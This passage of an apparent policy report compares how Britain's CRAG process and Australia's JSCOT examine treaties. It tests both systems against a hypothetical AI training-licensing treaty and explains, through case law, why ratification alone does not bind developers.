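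The treaty was defeated against JSCOT's formal advice, but partly because of JSCOT's inquiry. The Labor dissent drew on evidence from the inquiry's witnesses, and without the inquiry backbenchers might not have known how contentious the treaty was. A treaty imposing duties on AI developers could fail in the same way. It would probably need a bill or regulations, and a public inquiry would have given opponents arguments to use by the time the Senate voted.

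### Too late to change the text

Critics have often called JSCOT a rubber stamp. Devika Hovell, an international lawyer, told the ten-year review that the committee "cannot be said to provide a real check on executive power", and that its hearings, which rarely changed anything, gave government decisions unearned legitimacy. Twomey, secretary to the 1995 Senate inquiry, called it "a powerful and effective committee". Alexander Downer, the Foreign Minister who introduced the reforms, said in 2006 that the reforms had helped fill a "democratic deficit" while leaving the executive able to act decisively.

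Hovell and Twomey were partly judging different things. Hovell acknowledged that the reforms had made treaty-making more open, and Ducker agreed that officials now consult more widely and take more care because they expect to answer in public. Twomey accepted that the government still had sole control over ratification. JSCOT has clearly improved what Parliament and the public know about treaties, but there is much less evidence that it changes government decisions.

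A large part of the problem is that JSCOT examines treaties after they have been negotiated. The Parliament of Australia's *The role of parliament in treaty making*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report of June 2015, records complaints from business as well as from unions and campaigners. The Australian Industry Group, which represents employers, said that whenever it raised a concern at this stage, officials replied that they could not reopen a negotiated text. The unions doubted that JSCOT had the time or staff to examine trade agreements, some of which run to more than 1,000 pages. One witness, a Dr Moir, concluded from the government's reply on the counterfeiting agreement that JSCOT had no effect at all, but the example is an odd one because Australia did not ratify that agreement.

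JSCOT can examine a treaty earlier if a minister or either House refers it, but the Law Council of Australia, the national lawyers' body, told the 2015 inquiry that no foreign minister had ever referred one during negotiations. The senators recommended letting members of Parliament and their advisers read draft treaty texts in confidence. The government had just offered to show members the draft Trans-Pacific Partnership if they promised to keep it secret for up to four years after the agreement took effect. Confidential access would let a few parliamentarians influence an AI treaty before signature, but they could not consult outside experts about the text.

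JSCOT reviewed the treaty-making process and made five recommendations in August 2021, mostly about trade agreements. In DFAT's *Australian Government response to the Joint Standing Committee on Treaties report* (2022), ministers accepted three, one only in principle. They agreed to publish their aims before each trade negotiation, brief JSCOT twice a year on current trade talks, and support putting documents about minor treaty actions on the committee's website. They "noted" the other two, which asked them to consider confidentiality agreements with interested groups and independent economic analysis of trade agreements.

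The fair-trade network AFTINET called the proposals modest but welcomed them as the first changes that a government-dominated committee had recommended, although JSCOT had asked governments in 2008 and again in 2012 to table their aims for trade negotiations. Labor, then in opposition, wanted ministers to adopt all five recommendations urgently. It won office in May 2022, yet in April 2024 a parliamentary committee was still recommending an independent review of every proposed trade and investment agreement (Parliament of Australia, *Strengthening Australia's approach to trade negotiations*, 2024). As in Britain, the extra openness is mainly for trade, so these promises would not require a government negotiating an AI safety treaty to publish its aims.

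### Consulting the states

Australia's states pressed hard for the 1996 reforms because the federal Parliament can use its external affairs power to implement a treaty on a subject the states would otherwise control. Dick Adams, a founding member of JSCOT, lost his seat in the Tasmanian parliament after the Commonwealth relied on an environmental treaty to stop the state from building a dam. He recalled that nobody in Tasmania had understood the treaty, because no parliamentary committee had examined it.

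Two bodies are meant to give the states a voice. Federal and state officials meet twice a year in the Standing Committee on Treaties to go through a schedule of treaties under negotiation or consideration, and the states can ask for briefings. The Treaties Council, made up of the Prime Minister, premiers and chief ministers, was supposed to deal with treaties of particular concern to the states. It met in 1997 and had not met again by 2007, although several premiers had asked for a meeting. Twomey reports that the states were fairly satisfied with the reforms overall but regarded the Council as a failure.

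State officials also complained at the ten-year review that the Commonwealth tended to treat listing a treaty on the schedule as consultation. Queensland wanted the Commonwealth to tell premiers directly when it decided to negotiate a treaty that could affect them. Queensland had also begun tabling treaty documents in its own parliament so that a state committee could examine them. None of this lets a state block a treaty. In 1995 the states had sought indirect protection by proposing that each House of the federal Parliament be able to veto ratification. They hoped that the Senate, where every state has the same number of senators, might act for them.

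### Why Parliament has no veto

Proposals for a veto date back to at least 1987, when the constitutional lawyer Geoff Lindell suggested one to an official review of the Constitution, which rejected it. In 1994 and 1995 Senator Vicki Bourne, of the Australian Democrats, introduced bills that came closer to a workable scheme. Under the second, Parliament would have approved a treaty automatically unless a member of either House asked for it to be considered within 15 sitting days. If one did, the government would have needed that House's approval before joining. Farming and mining groups wanted such a parliamentary check, and Downer, then Leader of the Opposition, promised to consider a parliamentary vote on treaties. The bill lapsed when the government called the 1996 election, and Downer's reforms as Foreign Minister did not include a vote.

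The Constitution probably allowed Parliament to require its approval for treaties. Some lawyers questioned whether an ordinary statute could restrict the treaty power, since that power comes from section 61. Sir Maurice Byers, a former Solicitor-General, thought that Parliament could regulate the power but could not take it away by forbidding ministers to ratify without Parliament's permission. Most expert witnesses and the Attorney-General's Department disagreed with him, and *Trick or Treaty?* found "little reason to doubt" that Parliament could impose limits. The senators still left the question of a veto to the future treaties committee, saying that so important a step needed more public debate.

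In 2012 Bob Katter, an MP from Queensland, introduced a bill to require both Houses to approve every treaty. JSCOT found the bill unworkable because Parliament would have had to vote on many routine treaties and there was no exception for emergencies. A veto could be designed without these faults, and Bourne's scheme would have let routine treaties through without a vote. In 2003 a Senate committee had suggested a single vote on each trade treaty together with its implementing legislation, but the government replied that this would weaken its negotiating position. In 2015 the senators called for a stronger parliamentary role but again did not recommend a veto, partly because earlier attempts had won so little political support.

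Opponents also consider a Senate veto undemocratic, because Tasmania has as many senators as New South Wales. Jeannie Paterson, a legal academic, added in 1995 that a deadlock would be hard to break. If the Senate keeps rejecting a bill, the government can ask for an election for both Houses, but it could not do so if the Senate refused to approve a treaty. Another witness replied that a Senate opposed to a treaty would be unlikely to pass the implementing legislation anyway. He was right about treaties that need legislation, which would probably include one regulating AI developers. For such treaties, a veto would mainly prevent the government from ratifying first and asking Parliament for the legislation afterwards.

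## The two systems compared on one hypothetical AI treaty

Suppose a group of governments agrees on a Training Treaty, invented here for comparison. Each party must require a licence for any training run on its territory that uses more than 10^27 computing operations, admit international inspectors to the data centres involved, and report serious incidents to the other parties within 72 hours. An annex sets the computing threshold, which the parties can change by a two-thirds vote. The treaty is subject to ratification and enters into force three months after the tenth state ratifies. A party can leave on 12 months' notice.

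Both countries would probably need new legislation to create the licensing system and to let inspectors into private buildings.

### From signature to ratification

Britain could sign first, because CRAG requires nothing of ministers before signature, whereas Australian departments should allow about eight weeks for ministers and the Executive Council to approve the text. After signature, the treaty would go before the British Parliament for 21 sitting days and before Australia's for 20. Only days when both Houses sit count, so the wait depends heavily on the time of year.

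The British government laid its agreement with the European Union on Gibraltar before Parliament on 14 July 2026 (Gibraltar Chronicle, 2026). If it had laid the Training Treaty on the same day, the 21 sitting days would have lasted until about 27 October. According to UK Parliament's *Recess dates and non-sitting periods*, the Commons did not sit from 17 July to 31 August or from 16 September to 11 October. If both Houses sat from Monday to Thursday the rest of the time, the period would include two sitting days in July, nine in September and ten in October, and would take 105 calendar days. Any Friday on which both Houses sat would shorten this by a day. Ministers laid the match-fixing treaty on 4 June, and its original 21 sitting days would have taken only 39 calendar days because there was no recess in that period.

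If MPs had voted against the Training Treaty on 27 October and a minister had laid a statement in reply the next day, the objection would have added about six weeks. The Lords planned a break from the end of business on 4 November until 9 November, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026). The second period would therefore have had one sitting day in October and 20 in November and December, ending on 7 December.

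For Australia, the 2025 calendar is the easiest to use because it marks the joint sitting days. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Proposed Parliamentary sittings* (2025) lists seven in late July, four in late August, four in early September and four in late October. If the government had tabled the treaty on 22 July, the twentieth joint sitting day, counting that one, would have been 3 November, 104 calendar days later. This is almost the same as the British result for July. But the quickest run of 20 joint sitting days that spring, from 25 August to 27 November, took 94 calendar days, compared with Britain's 39.

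The government's choice of category can matter as much as the date. If it had classed the Training Treaty as an ordinary major treaty, the period would have been 15 days instead of 20 and would have ended on 4 September. The five extra days came after a seven-week gap and would have delayed ratification by two months.

Australia's 2026 calendar gives a similar result. The Point's *Parliament sits for less than half the year* (2025) lists 14 weeks in which both Houses would sit and four in which the House of Representatives would sit during Senate committee hearings. *Manager of Opposition Business* (Hawke, 2025) gives 66 planned House sitting days over those 18 weeks, or about 3.7 a week. At that rate, the 14 weeks when both Houses sit contain about 51 sitting days, so 20 such days would take about 20 weeks on average, which fits DFAT's advice to allow four to six months.

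The two countries' timetables differ most at the end of the year. If both governments presented the treaty on Monday 7 December 2026, seven of Britain's 21 joint sitting days would fall before Christmas. The Lords returns on 5 January (Kennedy 2026, *House of Lords Recess Dates*), so the other 14 would end on 27 January, or up to three sitting days earlier if the Commons also sat on the Fridays when the Lords plans to sit. Australia's Parliament rose on 27 November and does not return until February (Brown 2026, *PM gets some scores on the board but it's only half-time*), so the Australian period would not start until then. If the 2027 calendar resembled that of 2026, the period would probably end in May or June.

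A summer break can delay an inquiry by the Joint Standing Committee on Treaties (JSCOT). The government tabled a treaty establishing a fund for disaster resilience in the Pacific on 30 October 2025, and JSCOT's *Treaty being considered* lists its public hearing on 19 February 2026, 16 weeks later. A defence treaty with Papua New Guinea, tabled on 25 November, had its hearing on 23 March. An election can disrupt an inquiry more seriously. When the Governor-General dissolved the House on 28 March 2025, JSCOT ceased to exist and its unfinished inquiries lapsed, according to the committee's web page.

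Even so, the time needed to pass implementing laws, rather than the examination periods, may decide when the Training Treaty takes effect. Britain and Australia signed a free trade agreement in December 2021, which then went through both systems. The British government laid it before Parliament in June 2022 and refused to guarantee MPs a debate or a vote. According to *Briefing CPTPP Scrutiny Period 1* (2024), by the campaign group Baby Milk Action, the Commons discussed it only through an urgent question on the second-to-last of the 21 days. Australia passed its implementing laws in November 2022, but Britain did not finish its own until March 2023. The agreement entered into force at the end of May, ten months after the British waiting period ended. A bill to create an AI licensing system would be more contentious than one about tariffs and public procurement, and could easily take as long.

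### An urgent version

Now suppose that a serious AI incident leads governments to sign the Training Treaty on 7 December 2026. The treaty enters into force once ten states ratify it, and the governments want that to happen before the new year. A British minister who judged the case exceptional could ratify that day and lay the treaty before Parliament as soon as practicable afterwards. Australia's Foreign Minister could certify the treaty as urgent, and the Executive Council could approve signature and ratification without waiting for JSCOT. Neither parliament could prevent ratification in time, unless one of the British Houses passed a resolution against the treaty before the minister acted.

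The urgent routes remove the wait for Parliament's views, but Parliament must still pass the legislation. Britain would have a slight advantage because its Parliament sits until 17 December and can legislate very quickly if the parties agree. Negotiators finished the trade agreement between the UK and the EU on 24 December 2020, and Parliament passed the whole bill to implement it on 30 December. The Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament, criticised this haste in *Parliament's role in scrutinising the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement*, noting that the Commons had spent five days over three months on the bill for the Single European Act, which created the EU's single market.

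Australia would have to recall its Parliament from the summer break or leave its commitment without domestic legal force until February. If the treaty entered into force in the meantime, Australia would be obliged to the other parties to run a licensing system that it did not have. The government would do better to sign at once and ratify in February, or to negotiate a few months' grace to set up the licensing system. The duty to report incidents could start sooner, because officials could pass on what they already knew while Parliament considered how to make developers tell them more.

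This table compares the two sets of rules, including those on withdrawal.

| | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis of the check | Statute: Part 2 of CRAG | Government policy; both Houses create JSCOT by resolution |
| Trigger | A treaty that needs ratification | A proposed treaty action, with a lighter process for minor ones |
| Length | 21 sitting days; 39 to 105 calendar days in the examples above | 20 joint sitting days for the most significant treaties; typically four to six months |
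| Who can delay | The Commons, 21 sitting days at a time and without limit; ministers can extend the first period | JSCOT, by taking longer, if the government chooses to wait |
| Who can block | No one under CRAG; the Commons can reject any necessary bill, which the Lords can usually only delay | No one through JSCOT; either House can reject any necessary bill |
| Urgent route | A minister decides that the case is exceptional and informs Parliament before or after ratifying | The Foreign Minister certifies urgency or sensitivity |
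| Withdrawal | Ministers alone, unless leaving would itself change domestic law | Executive Council approval, normally after JSCOT's examination; no vote |

### Leaving the treaty

British ministers can take the country out of most treaties without asking Parliament, because CRAG covers ratification but not withdrawal. In February 2024, the government announced that the UK would leave the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. Ministers needed no vote in either House, and the UK left in April 2025.

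The Supreme Court identified an exception in the *Miller* case of January 2017. It held that ministers needed an Act of Parliament, and could not rely on the prerogative, to start the UK's departure from the EU, because leaving would remove a source of domestic law and rights that Parliament had recognised by statute.

*Miller* might prevent ministers from withdrawing from the Training Treaty without Parliament's approval, depending on how Parliament drafted the implementing Act. If the Act itself required developers to hold a licence, that duty would continue after the UK left the treaty. Domestic law would stay much the same, so ministers could probably give notice of withdrawal alone. If the Act instead required developers to obey whatever rules the treaty currently imposed on the UK, withdrawal would leave them with no duties under the Act, and an opponent could argue more strongly that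 only Parliament could authorise it.

Australia consults Parliament more consistently. JSCOT's *Terms of Reference* cover "proposed treaty actions" as well as new treaties, and DFAT counts withdrawal as a treaty action. Under the government's policy, a proposal to leave the Training Treaty should therefore go to JSCOT before ministers give notice. But as with ratification, ministers could ignore the committee's advice or claim that the matter was too urgent to wait.

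The treaty's 12-month notice period would probably reassure other parties more than either procedure. It would give them time to negotiate or prepare their own response, and it would bind the departing state under international law whatever its constitution allowed. But a state could spend the year building data centres and then start training without a licence on the day it left, so its partners would also want some evidence that a change of government or a developer's lobbying was unlikely to lead to withdrawal.

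### Dualist countries that hold a vote

Ireland, South Africa and Denmark have broadly dualist systems too, but their constitutions require parliament's approval for some treaties.

Article 29 of Ireland's constitution keeps an international agreement out of domestic law unless the Irish parliament decides otherwise. It also says that an agreement involving a charge on public funds does not bind the state until the Dáil, the lower house, has approved its terms. In the 1980s, a man named Gilliland challenged his extradition to the United States, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because the extradition treaty would cost public money and the Dáil had not approved its terms. An Irish government that agreed to share the cost of the Training Treaty's inspectors would also need the Dáil's approval. Technical and administrative agreements are exempt from this requirement, but a treaty licensing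 the most expensive AI projects in the world is very unlikely to qualify.

Under section 231 of South Africa's constitution, most agreements that need ratification bind the country only after both houses of parliament approve them. A treaty generally becomes domestic law only through a separate statute, although a provision clear enough to apply directly can become law once parliament has approved the treaty. In October 2016, the government gave notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court without consulting parliament. The High Court in Pretoria held the following February that this was unconstitutional because parliament had approved joining and so had to approve leaving. The government revoked the notice in March.

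Denmark's rule is the most explicit. Section 19 of its constitution requires the consent of its parliament, the Folketing, for any obligation that is of major importance or that the Folketing would have to help carry out. The government also needs the Folketing's consent to terminate a treaty that the Folketing approved. The Training Treaty would meet both tests, so a Danish government would need the Folketing's consent to join it and to leave it.

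These examples refute the claim that dualism makes a vote on a treaty unnecessary as a matter of constitutional logic. The vote decides whether ministers may make commitments to other states on the country's behalf, and a country can reasonably want that protection as well as the protection dualism gives its domestic law. A vote may still do more harm than good, but that depends on its effects on negotiation and on trust between states.

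A vote need not take much time. Fiji, which has a Westminster-style parliament, has joined the same Pacific fund that JSCOT was examining. Under its standing orders, a treaty goes to a committee, which has up to 30 days to report, and the government can then move a motion to approve it. According to the Parliament of Fiji (2026), members approved the fund's treaty on 28 April 2026. If the British government had to win a vote at the end of the 21 sitting days, the debate would add perhaps one day.

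### Does a vote make a promise more credible?

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) gives the standard account of how domestic approval affects international negotiations. It describes leaders as playing a "two-level game", bargaining with both foreign governments and domestic groups. A deal is possible only if it falls within each country's "win-set", the range of agreements that would win enough support at home. A country whose legislature must approve a treaty by a large majority tends to have a small win-set. This can help its negotiators, as Lords Goldsmith and Kerr argued, but if the win-sets are too small to overlap, no agreement is possible.

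Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it would gain from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it intends to comply but cannot get the necessary approval at home. The Training Treaty would be vulnerable to both. A British minister who ratified it before the licensing bill passed would risk involuntary defection. If prior approval were required, other states would learn of the problem while they could still adjust their plans.

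Lisa Martin went further in *Democratic Commitments* (2000), arguing that governments make more credible promises when legislators have an organised role in international cooperation. She reasoned that their involvement shows other states what the country will accept and makes it harder for the executive to reverse course later. Her evidence came from the United States and the European Union. Among EU members, she found that countries whose parliaments closely supervised their ministers' negotiations in Brussels had better records of turning single-market rules into national law, with Denmark the leading example. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the comparison covers only a few countries and Denmark's civil service might have implemented the rules well anyway.

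Julian Nyarko tested a related prediction in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019). He found that American agreements the Senate had approved as treaties lasted longer than those presidents had made by easier routes. It is hard to know how much the Senate vote itself contributes, because presidents may choose that route when they already expect an agreement to last. Senate approval also does not guarantee permanence. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, but President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 without asking the Senate.

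Critics of parliamentary consent can point to agreements that legislatures have stopped. In 1999, the US Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is still not in force because it cannot take effect until the United States and several other named countries ratify it. Executives also fear losing time. But a vote on implementing legislation carries similar risks. According to the Parliament of Australia, Canada's Senate refused in 1988 to pass the bill for a free trade agreement with the United States, which triggered an election. The government won, and the agreement took effect on schedule at the start of 1989.

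For the Training Treaty, an additional vote on joining would probably do little to make either country's promise more credible. Both parliaments would already have to pass a licensing law, and other governments could reasonably treat that as their consent. Those governments should look more closely at how easily each country could repeal the law. A British government with a Commons majority could repeal it even if the Lords objected, since they can usually only delay a bill by about a year. An Australian government would need the agreement of the Senate, where it seldom has a majority. Australia's promise would therefore be harder to obtain, but more durable once its Parliament had legislated.

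The speed of AI development strengthens the critics' case about updating the treaty. The computing threshold in the annex might need changing every year as developers found ways to train dangerous models with less computing power, and the rules would fall out of date if ten or more parliaments had to vote on each change. Letting the parties amend the annex themselves solves that problem, but it gives them a power that no parliament fully controls. Parliaments could limit the risk by approving a treaty that states what the threshold is for and how far the parties may move it.

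Speed is mostly a disadvantage in withdrawal, however. Each party would more willingly give up the chance to move ahead of its rivals if the others could not leave on a minister's decision alone. A rule like Denmark's would help, provided that ministers could still suspend the licensing limits quickly if another party cheated. The rule would be weaker in Britain than in Denmark, where minority governments are common, because a British government with a majority would normally win the vote. It would still have to defend its decision in public and keep its backbenchers' support.

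Either country could adopt such a rule without reforming its whole treaty system. The implementing Act could bar ministers from giving notice of withdrawal from the Training Treaty without Parliament's approval. Britain has limited the prerogative for particular treaties before. *Scrutiny and Approval* (Harrington 2008) records that a 2002 statute prevented ministers from ratifying any treaty that increased the European Parliament's powers unless an Act of Parliament had approved it. The Australian Parliament could probably impose a similar limit, if most of the experts at the Senate's 1995 inquiry were right. A later parliament could remove the restriction in either country, but the government would have to persuade it to do so before leaving the treaty.

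## Why ratifying a treaty does not bind a company

Ratifying the Training Treaty would not by itself bind a developer. It is roughly true that the executive can bind the state, and that a bound state must make the developers under its authority comply. But the duty to secure compliance falls on the state, which has to find a lawful way of performing it. Similarly, a landlord who promises a neighbour that the tenants will be quiet after ten o'clock cannot hold the tenants to that promise unless their leases allow it. Ministers therefore could not rely on ratification alone in place of a licensing Act.

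International courts also separate a private person's conduct from the state's duty to control it. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that their initial attack was not an act of the Iranian state, but that Iran had broken its own obligations by failing to protect the embassy. If a developer in Britain began an unlicensed training run, the other parties to the Training Treaty could complain that Britain had failed to prevent it. British law would determine whether a British minister could stop the run.

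### What the courts have decided

In 1890, Britain and France made a temporary agreement about lobster fishing on a stretch of the Newfoundland coast where France had treaty rights. Sir Baldwin Walker, a British naval officer, enforced it by taking over a Mr Baird's lobster factory. An Act had once authorised naval officers to enforce treaties in Newfoundland, but it had expired at the end of 1834 and nobody had revived it. Baird sued. Walker argued that the seizure was an "act of state", a matter of foreign policy that no court could examine. The Newfoundland court rejected this defence, and in August 1892 the Privy Council, the highest court of appeal for the colonies, upheld its decision.

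The decision in *Walker v Baird* was narrower than the rule lawyers often cite it for, that a treaty cannot take away a person's rights. The colonial law treatise *Responsible government in the Dominions* explains that the Privy Council expressly left open whether the agreement with France could have justified the seizure. It held only that Walker had to plead the agreement as his justification and could not put his conduct beyond the court's reach. The government could still have made that argument, but paid compensation instead. According to Hansard, a minister reported in March 1893 that all the claims in court had been settled for 5,500 dollars. Government lawyers probably doubted they would win, since even Walker's counsel had claimed only that treaties of peace and similar treaties could alter the law.

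The Privy Council stated the rule more fully in 1937, in a Canadian case about labour treaties. Lord Atkin said that making a treaty is an executive act, but that legislation is needed if performing it would change existing law. A government that takes on such obligations has to "run the risk of obtaining the assent of Parliament". *Treaties and Australian Law* (Cranwell 2001) traces the same rule through many Australian decisions. In one of the earliest, *Brown v Lizars* (1905), the High Court held that an extradition treaty did not authorise extradition without legislation.

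The rule also stops people from claiming rights under a treaty. The International Tin Council, an organisation of states based in London, bought and sold tin to steady the price. It ran out of money in October 1985, owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds, and they sued its member governments. In *JH Rayner v Department of Trade and Industry* (1990), the House of Lords held that the members did not have to pay. The creditors had contracted with the Council, which was a separate legal person in English law. They could not use the treaty under which it operated to claim against the governments, because Parliament had never made that treaty part of domestic law. For the same reason, someone harmed by an unlicensed AI model could not sue its developer for breaching the Training Treaty.

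The fullest modern explanation is in the UK Supreme Court's judgment on leaving the European Union, *R (on the application of Miller and another) v Secretary of State* (2017), known as *Miller*. The government argued that ministers could use the prerogative to alter domestic law. The Court replied that they could not change statute or common law in this way unless an Act permitted it. Ministers may make treaties without Parliament's authority only because treaties have no effect in domestic law. The dualist system, the judges wrote, "exists to protect Parliament not ministers". If ministers claimed power over developers by ratifying a treaty, they would therefore undermine the reason they are allowed to ratify treaties.

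For decades, EU law gave British companies duties that Parliament had not separately enacted, but it did so through an Act of Parliament, the European Communities Act 1972. The UK Supreme Court called that Act the "conduit pipe" between EU law and domestic law. The judges divided eight to three (Fairclough 2017, *New Judgment*), but they mainly disagreed over whether the Act allowed ministers to start withdrawal on their own. Lord Reed, who wrote the leading dissent, accepted that treaties do not change domestic law by themselves.

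In *Bradley v Commonwealth*, Australia's High Court considered a government order aimed directly at a private office. Rhodesia's white minority government had declared independence from Britain in 1965, and the UN Security Council had called on all states not to recognise or assist it. In 1973 Australia's Postmaster-General, the minister for post and telephones, ordered an end to all postal and telecommunications services for the Rhodesian Information Centre in Sydney. The centre's director, Mr Bradley, challenged the order. The government replied that the UN Charter obliged Australia to carry out the Security Council's decisions, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Interpretation of the external affairs power and reform proposals*.

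The Court ruled against the government on 10 September 1973. Chief Justice Barwick and Justice Gibbs held that ministers could not rely on the Charter or the resolutions because Parliament had not implemented either by legislation. The minister had some powers under the Post and Telegraph Act 1901, but the resolutions could not add to them. Britain had the same obligation under the Charter but, unlike Australia, had given its ministers a general power to perform it. The International Law Group's *Un security council resolutions (domestic enforcement of)* describes the United Nations Act 1946, which lets the British government carry out Security Council decisions by making orders.

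### A minister orders a laboratory to stop

Suppose Britain has ratified the Training Treaty, Parliament has not yet passed the licensing bill, and a London laboratory begins a training run above the threshold. A minister writes to order the laboratory to stop, citing only the treaty. No Act would authorise the order, so the run would be as lawful as it was before ratification. If officials entered the building without permission or cut off the power, the laboratory could sue them as Baird sued Walker, and a court would probably order them to stop.

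Parliament's examination of the treaty under CRAG would not help the minister, even if neither House had objected, because Parliament does not make law by staying silent. Even a vote in favour would not be enough. In *Miller*, the Supreme Court pointed out that regulations without authority from an Act are invalid even if both Houses have approved them by resolution. An Australian minister with a favourable JSCOT report would be in the same position. The laboratory could go straight to the High Court, which has jurisdiction under section 75 of the Constitution when someone seeks an injunction against a Commonwealth officer.

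Britain could meanwhile be in breach of the treaty, so the minister would have to find an existing Act that covered the case or ask Parliament for a new one. Persuasion might also work, since a laboratory that wanted government contracts or feared a harsher law later could well agree to pause, but it could resume whenever it liked.

If an existing Act gave the minister power to stop the run, the minister could generally treat the country's treaty obligations as a reason for using it, provided that this fitted the Act's purpose. The Act would then make the minister's order binding on the laboratory.

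### How a treaty can matter without legislation

Courts take some notice of treaties that Parliament has not implemented. They presume that Parliament did not intend to breach the country's treaty obligations, so where an Act is ambiguous they prefer the reading that fits the treaty. In Australia, Chief Justice Mason and Justice Deane said in 1995 that this presumption applies at least to legislation passed after the country joined the treaty, or with the treaty in mind.

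This presumption is the exception most likely to affect a developer. Suppose an existing Act required the operators of large data centres to report "serious incidents" but did not define the term. A court might interpret the term in line with the Training Treaty, and a developer would then have to report an event that it could otherwise have left unreported. But a court could not turn a duty to report incidents into a duty to hold a licence. It would also hesitate to adopt a doubtful reading that exposed the developer to criminal punishment.

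A broad power does not count as ambiguous merely because a minister could use it in a way that conflicts with a treaty. In *Brind* (1991), journalists challenged a ban on broadcasting the voices of people who spoke for certain Northern Irish organisations. They argued that the Home Secretary had to use his statutory power over broadcasters consistently with the European Convention on Human Rights, which was not yet part of domestic law. The House of Lords rejected this argument. A developer facing an order under a similarly broad power would have the same difficulty if it relied on protections in a treaty that Parliament had not implemented.

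Treaties can also influence the common law, the part of the law that judges develop. When the Australian High Court recognised Aboriginal title to land in *Mabo* (1992), Justice Brennan called international law "a legitimate and important influence", especially where it declares universal human rights. Later that year, in *Dietrich*, a man convicted of importing heroin at a trial where he had no lawyer appealed, relying partly on a treaty right to legal assistance. The Court allowed his appeal because the trial was unfair, but Chief Justice Mason and Justice McHugh would not use the treaty to declare a right that Australian law had never recognised.

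Someone injured by an AI system who sued for negligence might cite a treaty's safety tests as evidence of what a careful developer would do. A judge might find that persuasive, particularly if other developers already ran the tests. If the claim succeeded, the developer would have to pay damages partly because it had fallen below an international standard. However, the claimant would still have to prove harm and causation, and a court would be unlikely to stop a training run merely because the developer had skipped a test.

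#### Legitimate expectations after *Teoh*

For a few years, Australian courts gave ratification itself a limited legal effect. Ah Hin Teoh had a wife and children in Australia and was applying to stay permanently when a court convicted and imprisoned him. Immigration officials refused his application because of the conviction and decided to deport him. Australia had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes a child's best interests a primary consideration, but Parliament had not implemented it.

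The High Court of Australia ruled for Teoh by four to one in *Minister of State for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs v. Ah Hin Teoh* (1995). The majority held that by ratifying the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the government had told Australians, as well as the world, that it would comply. Unless ministers or Parliament indicated otherwise, people could therefore have a "legitimate expectation" that officials would treat children's interests as a primary consideration. An official who intended not to do so had to warn those affected and hear their case, but could still decide against them.

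On 10 May 1995, soon after the ruling, the Foreign Minister and the Attorney-General declared that joining a treaty should not raise any such expectation. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Treaties and Domestic Law*, they complained that officials could not tell which of Australia's many treaties might apply to a decision. The government introduced a bill to reverse the ruling in June, but it never became law. Peter Bayne, a legal academic, thought the Court had come close to requiring officials to take account of treaties that Parliament had not implemented. That somewhat overstates the decision, because ministers and Parliament could displace the expectation, but it helps explain why the government reacted so strongly.

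The judges themselves later abandoned the idea. In *Lam* (2003), the High Court of Australia doubted that *Teoh* was correct. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Refashioning legitimate expectations* (2015), Justice Hayne asked how an expectation arises, whose expectations matter and what makes one legitimate. In *Minister for Immigration and Border Protection v WZARH* (2015), one official interviewed a Sri Lankan asylum seeker, but another, who never met him, recommended rejecting his claim. He won because the process was unfair, but three of the High Court judges called legitimate expectation "both unnecessary and unhelpful". Australian officials must still act fairly, but someone challenging their decision would now struggle to rely on ratification alone.

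Even before *Lam*, *Teoh* would not have helped a government to control a developer, because the expectation it recognised concerned how officials would behave. A developer might have relied on that expectation against the government. For example, if the Training Treaty required inspectors to protect licence applicants' trade secrets, a laboratory could have asked for a hearing before officials disclosed its model weights.

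#### Custom, war and emergency

Some international law comes from custom, meaning practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. Elizabeth Evatt, a former Chief Justice of Australia's Family Court, told the Senate inquiry of 1995 that parts of this customary law can apply in Australia through the common law, without legislation, though a statute can override them. English courts take a broadly similar view but will not use custom to create new crimes. In *R v Jones* (2006), protesters at British military bases argued that they had been trying to prevent a crime of aggression against Iraq. The House of Lords accepted that customary law recognised the crime, but held that only Parliament could make aggression an offence in domestic law.

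Customary international law could conceivably bind a company. In 2020, the Supreme Court of Canada allowed Eritrean workers to continue a claim against Nevsun, a Canadian mining company, over alleged forced labour and torture at an Eritrean mine. The majority thought the company could arguably be liable for breaching that law, but the parties settled before any court decided whether it was. The rules against slavery and torture are old and almost universally accepted. States have no comparable practice of licensing frontier training runs, so a court would have no customary rule to apply to those runs.

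War gives ministers more direct powers. Under the prerogative, the Crown may then destroy property to defend the country, presumably including a data centre that an enemy was about to capture. A declaration of war can also change how existing laws apply, for instance by turning some people into enemy aliens whose property the state may confiscate. Outside wartime, the government once extended Britain's territorial waters, which made broadcasts from ships in the added area criminal under an existing statute. None of these powers depends on ratifying a treaty. Some lawyers would add that peace treaties and treaties about the rights of countries at war can take effect without legislation, but Cranwell thinks these exceptions matter little in practice today.

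A dangerous training run in peacetime would not trigger the war powers. Ministers would also have to follow any statute on the subject. During the First World War, the British government took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London under the prerogative and claimed that the owners had no legal right to compensation. In 1920 the House of Lords held that a statute already regulated such seizures, so the government had to follow it and compensate the owners.

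Ministers probably have most power over a company when its business depends on something that a treaty provides. In the 1970s, Laker Airways had a statutory licence to fly between London and New York, but under an aviation treaty it also needed the British government to designate it as one of the country's airlines. Ministers tried to withdraw the designation, but the Court of Appeal stopped them because this would have made the licence useless. Laker would have had a much weaker case if it had not held the licence. An AI treaty could create a similar dependence if it let each government list the laboratories allowed to import restricted chips. A minister could then badly hurt a developer by leaving it off the list, even though the treaty imposed no duties on the developer in domestic law.

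### Should treaties put duties on companies directly?

Governments could write a treaty that said "every developer shall obtain a licence". They seldom do, mainly because they want to decide for themselves how to regulate their own companies. Few international courts could enforce such a rule, also. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states. When governments negotiated the statute of the International Criminal Court in 1998, France proposed giving the court power over companies, but the governments could not agree, partly because many legal systems did not recognise corporate crime.

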